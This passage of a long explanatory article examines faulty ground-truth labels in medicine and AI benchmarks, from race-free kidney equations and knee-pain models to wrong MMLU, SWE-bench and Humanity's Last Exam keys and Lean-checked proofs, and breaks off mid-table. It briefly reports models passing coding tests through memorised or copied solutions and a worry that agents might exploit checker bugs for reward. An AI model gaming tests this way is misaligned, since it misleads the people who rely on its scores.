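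HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* reported a second study, by Hsu and colleagues, with a less favourable result. Leaving out race made estimates for Black participants less accurate and more often too low. Equations that used genetic ancestry instead of race gave similar estimates to those that used race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* notes that the error in Hsu's study persisted after the researchers adjusted for various other influences on creatinine.

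Direct measurement can show how large these errors are and whom they affect, but not which errors are more acceptable. An estimate that is too high may delay treatment for a failing kidney, while one that is too low may lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug. The task force and its critics could therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about the formula.

*Cystatin C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without the factor for Black patients. A laboratory that follows this advice would report an estimate of 54 for the man with a creatinine of 1.4, whatever his race, while an American laboratory would report 58. When Inker and colleagues tested the 2009 equation without the factor, it underestimated GFR in Black participants by a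 median of 7.1.

The two American teams do agree on a solution, which is to measure cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter and whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Hsu and colleagues found that estimates based on cystatin C were accurate for Black participants without any term for race or ancestry. Inker and colleagues got their best race-free results by combining it with creatinine. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes another cystatin C equation, from a European consortium, that also performed well. The review also notes that the developers of the common equations seldom included cancer patients in their studies.

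The same difficulty arises in other populations. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* measured GFR directly in 412 people at a hospital in Chandigarh to find out which equations work there. Preliminary evidence had suggested that the 2009 creatinine equation substantially overestimates GFR in Indians, to whom it never applied the race factor. That equation divided people into Black and everyone else, a distinction that mattered in American studies, but the second group included people for whom the equation was wrong.

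### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a gradual breakdown of the joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. The scale dates from 1957, and its developers worked with white British patients. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* observes that the grade compresses joint space width, bone spurs, alignment and other features into one number, and that different readers apply it inconsistently. The paper adds that automated classifiers increasingly assign the grade instead of radiologists, so the scale now also serves as a training label.

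Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients with the same X-ray grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade does not capture. These explanations call for different treatment, since surgery can help only with problems in the joint.

In 2021 a team led by Emma Pierson tested them by changing the label. It used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study in which patients had regular X-rays and filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee. The team trained a neural network to predict the patient's pain score from the X-ray, using 25,049 images from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 others. The team also had the network predict the grade and 18 other signs that radiologists had recorded, to steer it towards medically meaningful features. But it chose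 between versions of the network only by how well they predicted pain.

The comparison used a simple formula:

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

Here, "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and b is the difference in pain between the two groups when their disease is equally severe. The team calculated b twice, measuring severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction. If the extra pain came entirely from outside the knee, no measure taken from an X-ray should shrink b by much, unless the image also contained information about those outside causes.

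On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1. The network's prediction also accounted for more of the difference in pain between patients with higher and lower incomes (32%, compared with 16% for the grade).

This could affect who gets surgery, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. As a rough rule, the team counted a knee as potentially eligible for surgery if it had severe pain and a high grade. Under that rule, 11% of Black patients' knees were eligible, compared with 22% when the network's score replaced the grade. The team called this analysis speculative because it had no data on how surgeons decide.

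### Pain as a label

Using reported pain as a label also assumes that people use the questionnaire in the same way and can tell knee pain from pain that starts elsewhere. A cause of pain that leaves no trace in the image, such as stress at work, acts like random label error and only makes the network less accurate. But if the cause is correlated with something visible, such as body weight, the network can learn it as though it were joint damage.

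Researchers also turn pain into a label in different ways. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* lists models that predict a patient's pain score, models that predict whether the score passes a threshold, and models that sort patients by whether their pain rose, fell or stayed the same over four visits. A patient with severe but stable pain would be a serious case if labelled by score, but would only be labelled as unchanged in the third kind of model.

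Misleading clues are a reasonable concern with these X-rays. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used images from the same study to show how easily a network finds shortcuts, patterns that predict the label without any medical connection to it. Their models could predict with surprising accuracy whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer, Dartmouth Health reported. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and outcomes varied between the clinics that took the X-rays, so a network that recognised the clinic could use it as a shortcut.

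Pierson's team had checked for several such problems. It trained the network on four of the five clinics and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each clinic was the test set once. On average, the network's score still accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. The score also kept most of its predictive power after the team adjusted for clinic, age, weight and other factors. A heat map for one typical image showed that the network relied on the joint itself. The heat map is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there, as *Mask of Truth* found with photographs of the eye.

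A harder problem is that networks can often detect a patient's race from medical images. If the network learned to associate pain with harmless features that vary by race, adjusting for its score would shrink the gap without revealing any damage. Pierson's team showed that the score predicts pain even after adjusting for race, so it does more than detect race. But that doesn't show how much of the 43% comes from damage.

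Another of the team's experiments gives a more cautious estimate. The team trained a network without any Black patients, so it could hardly have learned to associate signs of being Black with pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team concluded that diverse training data helps the network find relevant damage. That is plausible, but race-related clues could also have contributed to the difference.

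The score passed one check that did not depend on reported pain. Among patients with the same initial grade, those with worse network scores tended to have slightly worse grades at later visits. The network accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between patients and the grade for 10%, so most of the variation remained unexplained. The team could not say which features the network had found, so radiologists cannot yet learn to look for them.

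*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used electronic health records and machine learning to study racial gaps in pain and knee replacement across clinical types of knee osteoarthritis. Some developers now avoid the radiologist's grade altogether. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* tried the grade as a model input but left it out, because the goal was a system that needed no expert assessment.

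### Five tools in one hospital

The knee grade leaves out some of what a radiologist sees, and labels for diagnostic software usually also omit how the radiologist reached a conclusion. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent eleven months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital they call Urbanside. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, deciding whether to adopt five AI tools.

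All five tools came with impressive performance figures. The managers paid most attention to the AUC, which is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The managers then tested each tool on their own patients, using answers they had chosen as ground truth.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth |
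|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region (a similar measure) | Outlines by one of four experts, checked by a specialist | Outlines by one specialist |
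| Finding cancer in mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |
| Classifying lumps in breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |

None of the tools met expectations. One manager called the tumour outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The managers investigated and found several explanations.

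Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish what experts conclude, which they call know-what, from how experts work, which they call know-how. A label records only the conclusion. In practice, a radiologist compares a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. In the study of the mammogram tool, however, the radiologists saw only the current image, because the developers wanted people and software to have the same information. The comparison was fair in that sense, but the tool's reported lead was over radiologists working without their usual evidence. The ultrasound tool likewise used two cropped images and none of the clinical information that the hospital's doctors considered essential.

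Labels also included local choices that a newcomer could easily miss. These choices weren't mistakes, but they changed which answer counted as correct. Hospitals use different atlases to judge bone age, so a tool trained on one standard will seem wrong to doctors trained on another. For the chest tool, the managers decided to count an enlarged heart as "normal", which changed how many patients moved to the front of the queue.

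The managers eventually began to doubt their ground truth. When they projected one of their tumour outlines on a screen, they could not agree where the edges should be. Radiologists often disagree, and studies that the paper cites put diagnostic errors at 10 to 20% of cases. In practice, radiologists manage this uncertainty by consulting colleagues, ordering another scan or seeing the patient again, but a label turns their conclusion at one moment into a settled fact.

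Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels based on experts' conclusions are a poor measure of a tool where knowledge is uncertain. Their evidence on the two breast tools is more mixed. The developers had used biopsies and later follow-up, which the profession regards as the better standard, but the hospital mostly replaced these with one radiologist's opinion. When tool and radiologist disagreed in the pilot, the tool may sometimes have been right. One manager recalled many cases in which the mammogram tool was wrong and many in which the radiologist was. The paper reports managers' reactions to the pilots but gives no accuracy figures that would show how far each tool fell short.

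The hospital also weighed more than accuracy in its decisions. It set aside both breast tools because their benefits were unclear and the ultrasound tool seemed to slow doctors down. It went ahead with the tumour and bone-age tools because its existing methods were so unreliable that even a flawed tool might improve on them. It also went ahead with the chest tool, which only changed the order in which radiologists read the images. A false alarm would waste a little time, and a doctor would still make the diagnosis.

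In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise buyers to find out what ground truth a tool's developers used before relying on its reported performance. Image models have improved greatly since 2019, but the advice still applies because better models do not correct faulty labels.

### The need for a second measurement

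Researchers found the faults in these labels because they had another measurement of the same patients. The hospital that used cost as a label also had blood test results, researchers had measured GFR directly in thousands of people, and the Osteoarthritis Initiative had asked its patients about pain. Without these other measurements, the cost score would have passed its test, and Black patients' extra knee pain would have seemed to come from outside the joint.

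Such data are often scarce. According to National Academies slides on the knee study, every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with the patient's account of pain are much harder to find. Biopsies are costly and invasive, and doctors perform them mainly on patients who already look ill, so they reveal little about the cancers that everyone missed. Follow-up takes a year or more, and some patients never come back.

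Urbanside had no such measurement for bone age or the edges of a brain tumour. Its managers asked more radiologists, but they could learn only that the experts disagreed, and no later test would show which radiologist had been right.

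## Benchmark answer keys that turn out to be wrong

The radiologists at Urbanside could not agree where a tumour ended, and no later test could settle it. Most questions researchers ask language models are easier to settle, because someone can look up the answer or work it out. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. When models were much weaker than the people who wrote the questions, a few errors in the key made little difference. These errors matter much more now, because the answers a strong model still gets marked wrong include some that are right where the key is wrong.

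### How people make the key

Benchmarks often reuse older material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% took material from human exams and other existing sources, 31.2% included items generated by a language model, and 43.3% had new questions written by hand. A mistake in an old exam can therefore spread to several benchmarks. In 81.3% of the benchmarks reviewed, at least part of the score came from exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with the key and nobody considers whether another answer might also be right.

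Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a widely used benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Some of its keys are plainly wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found one that defines a parsimonious statistical model as one with too many variables, the opposite of what the term means. Another question refers to the situation in "question 21", which the model never sees. Truong's summary of the paper for Stanford also describes faults in the grading program, such as accepting "4" but rejecting "4.00". *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) used reviewers' checks of samples from the benchmark to estimate that 6.49% of its questions contain an error of some kind. Of the virology questions reviewed, 57% contained errors. The corrected sample, MMLU-Redux, has since served as a reference for other audits.

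### What a wrong key does to a score

Take a four-option test on which 6.5% of the keys are wrong, and suppose that a model's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, its expected score is

0.935a + 0.065(1 − a)/3.

The second term covers the cases in which the model and the key happen to pick the same wrong option out of three.

| True accuracy | Expected score | Share of recorded "mistakes" on which the model is right |
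|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.1% | 13% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 37% |
| 97% | 90.8% | 68% |
| 99% | 92.6% | 87% |

Nearly all the mistakes recorded for the weakest model in the table are real, while most of those recorded for the strongest come from errors in the answer key. The score also understates progress among the best models. Raising true accuracy from 97% to 99% cuts a model's true error rate by two-thirds, but its recorded error rate falls only from 9.2% to 7.4%.

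A perfect model would score 93.5% on this test. A model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong keys, either because it saw them in training or because it learned the same misconception as the person who wrote them.

### Twelve models and 69 disputed questions

On 1 December 2026 Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that used strong models to look for wrong keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same option, but the key gave a different one.

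MMLU-Redux's expert reviewers had already checked 34 of the disputed questions and found the key wrong every time. Yue and Vance reviewed the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions open. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other.

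One disputed question was about the effect on American net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer key listed both as falling. All twelve models gave the standard answer, that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP measures what a country produces, and the purchase adds as much to spending as it subtracts from net exports.

The 34 earlier rulings are stronger evidence because those experts weren't responding to the twelve models. But the corrections have been public since 2024, and the models may have learned some of them in training. For the other 29, Yue and Vance knew that twelve models' answers differed from the key, which could have swayed them on close calls. That knowledge would hardly matter for a question as basic as the one about imports.

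Looking for unanimous answers also misses most of the wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and on 51 of those at least one model disagreed with the others. Even accurate models often fall short of unanimity. If each of twelve models independently had a 97% chance of being right, all twelve would be right only 69% of the time.

### Coding tests

In a coding benchmark, the answer key is a set of tests that run on the model's program. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and the code change that fixed each bug. The model is given the bug report and the old code, but not the tests, and writes its own fix. It passes if the fix makes the failing tests succeed without breaking anything else.

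In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It abandoned that set in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For instance, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original code change had repaired three faults and the tests covered all three, but the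 description mentioned only one.

About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. If solving them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models already knew details of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes, which the hidden tests required but the task did not mention. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. Because faulty tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, a score near 80% could reflect almost any mixture of skill and memory.

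OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running the code and studying the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

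Some tests were again too strict, some prompts omitted requirements that the tests enforced, and some prompts pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered these weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents considered them the main fault in 4.1%.

Even on the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so the leading model's score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

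The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so nobody knows how many of the other 445 they would have rejected, or how often they would call an ordinary task broken. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how these benchmarks rank its models, although the finding about weak tests does not make its own scores look better.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions that experts around the world wrote with the aim of finding ones models could not answer. Each question was first tested on leading models and rejected if they answered it correctly. The remaining questions then went through two rounds of human review.

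Keeping only the draft questions that models miss raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and the models miss 20% of the other 950. Then 190 sound questions survive, along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers a bad question correctly doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. Questions with wrong keys now make up about 50 of 240, or 21%, up from 5%. Human reviewers then have to bring that share back down, working on questions that were chosen for being hard.

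In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. It used a literature-searching agent and outside experts to check the answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers to the 321 text-only questions in these subjects, supported about 50%, and left about 20% open to interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may be neither a gas nor chemically noble. The auditors blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong, and on a rule that excused reviewers from checking a question writer's full reasoning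 if it would take more than five minutes.

The exam's organisers responded with their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single expert's disagreement was enough to count an answer.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) later checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and explanation, the team compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team kept 668 questions unchanged. For 1,143 others, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose or combined them. Some of these had a correct key and needed only a better explanation. The remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam, stayed uncertain because the reviewers disagreed or lacked the expertise.

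On the corrected text-only exam, seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 rising from 33.4% to 43.3%. The models' ranking stayed the same, so the main effect of the faulty questions had been to lower every score. On the questions whose wording or answer the team had revised, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%. Its calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its success rate, fell from 63 to 28, so some of what had looked like overconfidence was confidence in right answers.

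The size of these gains is somewhat uncertain, because the revisers could see models' answers while they worked and because clarifying a confusing question also makes it easier.

### Confident learning

Expert review is slow, so researchers use models to choose which labels to review. One method is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang set out in 2021. It compares a classifier's predicted probabilities with the given labels.

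1. Divide the data into parts. Train a classifier on all parts but one and have it predict class probabilities for the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each class j, calculate a threshold: the average probability of class j among the examples labelled j.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class. If there are none, skip the example. Count the others in a table by given label i and likely class j.
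4. Scale each row of the table up to the full number of examples with that label. The entries where i and j differ estimate how many labels are wrong. Remove or recheck that many examples, starting with those where the classifier prefers j to i most strongly.

For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 X-rays, 800 labelled "normal" and 200 labelled "pneumonia", with probability thresholds of 0.9 for normal and 0.8 for pneumonia. If the classifier gives an X-ray labelled "normal" a 0.85 probability of pneumonia, the method flags the label as possibly wrong. If that probability is 0.7, the X-ray reaches neither threshold and the method skips it. If 600 of the "normal" X-rays reach the threshold for normal and 30 reach the one for pneumonia, the method estimates that 800 × 30/630, or about 38, of the "normal" labels are wrong. Separate thresholds account for a classifier that tends to be overconfident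 about one class and underconfident about another.

Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller applied the method to ten well-known test sets, and human checkers confirmed that about half of the labels it flagged were wrong. The method works best on accidental errors. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the example's true class. A faulty labeling convention breaks that assumption, and the method would flag nothing in the copying model from the thousand cases.

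Multiple-choice keys need a different version, because "option B" doesn't mean the same thing from one question to the next. An auditor can instead look at how a language model distributes probability across the options. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several signals of this kind on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had judged flawed. The signals identified between two and four of the nine, which is better than random inspection but still misses most of the flawed questions.

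### When models agree against the key

The approach that Yue and Vance took needs only the models' answers, and its strength depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently.

Let each model be right on 90% of four-option questions, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. Let 2% of the keys be wrong, which is roughly the minimum that Yue and Vance's figures imply (85 known errors plus 29 new ones in 5,406 questions). If the key is wrong, n models can all agree against it by all being right, with probability 0.9ⁿ. If the key is right, they must all choose the same wrong option, with probability 3 × (0.1/3)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the key is wrong when all n models agree against it is

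0.02 × 0.9ⁿ / [0.02 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.98 × 3 × (0.1/3)ⁿ].

This comes to 83% for two models and 99.3% for three. With twelve models, a false alarm would occur on fewer than one question in 100 quadrillion.

Real models do share mistakes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes this to overlapping training text and similar training objectives. A blog post, *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, describes a comparison of more than 350 models in which those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

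To account for this, suppose a small share of the questions are traps, on which every model gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because a misconception is common on the web. Each model's overall accuracy stays at 90%. The table shows the probability that the key is wrong when all the models agree on an answer that differs from it.

| Models | No traps | 0.1% traps | 1% traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 80% | 57% |
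| 3 | 99.3% | 93% | 60% |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 85% | 40% |

Suppose one question in a hundred is a trap that leads models to the same wrong answer. When twelve models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the models are then more likely to be wrong than the key is. Their agreement is also weaker evidence of an error in the key than agreement among three models would be. A trap works on twelve models as easily as on three, but when the key is wrong, twelve models are less likely than three to all be right, so traps make up a larger share of the unanimous cases.

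Traps seem to be rare for current models on MMLU. Even if the key is right in all six of Yue and Vance's open cases, those cases make up only about 0.1% of the questions. Traps seem to be more common on harder material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight AI candidates agreed at the first attempt. On three standard tests, between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers did not match the key, and on MedXpertQA, an expert-level test, 79.0% did not. Some of these mismatches will be errors in the key, but the mismatch alone is not enough to tell which.

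*From Small to Large* (2026) investigated such cases in another medical benchmark. It examined 94 questions that none of twelve models answered correctly according to the key, and on which at least eight models gave the same answer. A two-stage review found fault with the question or its key in 59 of the 94, and in 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

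p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 2.9%, and with a correlation of 0.26 it rises to 2.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using small classifiers that read the models' internal activations. In their tests, pairing models from different families reduced the rate of shared error only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose slightly.

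Measuring shared error normally requires a trusted answer key, which an auditor lacks. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, since the claims cannot both be true. The test gives only a minimum for shared error, because it misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one.

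When every model's answer disagrees with the key, there is good reason for a person to check the question. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) identified 134 questions in a 1,500-question image benchmark as candidates for human review because every usable model answer contradicted the key. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three disputed questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key in only one.

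### Wrong keys and badly chosen questions

Many of the faults that auditors find are in the question rather than the answer key. In the medical audit, *From Small to Large* had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 612 keys without seeing how the tested models had answered, and then had a second reviewer defend the published key against each objection. Of the 125 objections that survived, 25 concerned a wrong or outdated key, and 100 concerned a question that was ambiguous or had a second, equally defensible answer. Objections survived for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, and for none of 60 that all twelve solved. The result for the solved questions is partly due to the method, since an AI judge may have learned the same wrong answer that the models gave and the key lists.

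*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark of questions about photographs, each of which ten people had answered. For 13% of all questions, at most three of the ten gave the official answer. That share rose to 53% among the questions that every model failed.

Some answer keys can't be judged right or wrong because the question leaves out necessary details. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* includes an MMLU question that asks students to factor 36 − 9x². Three of the four options equal that expression, but the key accepts only the fully factored one, which the question doesn't ask for. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on a chemical energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole and scored zero because the key gave the same quantity per gram. Zhai and colleagues corrected a question about a technique in which one language model drafts text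 and another accepts or rejects each word. The question asked how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, which accounts for rounding differences on real chips. The corrected answer is always, which describes the algorithm without those hardware effects.

Experts also have trouble deciding what is at fault when a model's answer is marked wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students judged whether the benchmark, the automatic grader or the model was at fault in 250 rejected answers. Two students reviewed 196 of these, and they disagreed on 56. In 22 of the 56, one blamed the model and the other did not.

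A benchmark with clear questions and a correct answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues use the psychologists' term construct validity for how strongly a score supports a claim about the ability being tested. They separate the phenomenon, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the final claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the metric is exact matching. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument from anyone who treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

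Many benchmarks leave out part of that argument. About 78% of the benchmarks in the review came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% included evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are based on labels from 29 experts, whose agreement on a double-checked sample was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

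Comparing answers cannot expose this kind of fault, because the models and the key may all be right. A proof checker, which verifies mathematics without an answer key, would not expose it either. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could match every answer in the key and still fail on the same problems with larger numbers.

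## Machine-checked proofs as ground truth

A proof includes the reasons for its conclusion, whereas an exam's answer key lists only final answers. A program can check the proof's reasoning if someone writes out every step in a precise enough language. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The result of a Lean check depends much less on human judgment than a radiologist's grade does, but people still chose Lean's axioms, designed its checker and decided how to state each theorem.

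### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and must approve every proof.

Lean treats a proof as an object that the kernel can inspect. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To establish B, the author applies this function to a proof of A. The kernel checks that the function takes proofs of A and that the author has supplied one, and rejects the step otherwise. Long proofs consist of many such steps and can also cite results from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

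Lean users can postpone part of a proof by writing "sorry", a placeholder that closes any goal. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2. Lean flags every theorem that depends on a "sorry", so the gap is easy to find.

### The verdict as reward and test

Suppose a model receives a formal statement s and writes a proof p. Its reward can be

R(s, p) = 1 if the kernel accepts p as a proof of s, and 0 otherwise.

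Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody needs to know the proof in advance. Developers can therefore train a model on problems that no person has solved, and use the same proof checker to test it on new ones. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system with Lean in this way. AlphaProof contributed to a silver-medal performance on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The company described this result in a Nature paper, which Lean's timeline dates to November 2025. A model that surpasses all mathematicians could still get full marks when its proofs are checked with Lean, which would not be possible with an exam key that contains errors.

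A reward of 0 is less informative than a reward of 1, because it means only that this proof failed. The statement may still be true. To show that it is false, the model has to prove its negation.

Training also pushes a model towards whatever the checker accepts, including anything it accepts by mistake. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried AI agents would exploit a bug in Lean instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who develops Lean, had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

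### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number s and encodes information about the prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) states that if this is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

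On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such code: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour.

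The mathematicians Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published detailed records of their checks in 2026, Sutherland in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or missing steps | No errors |
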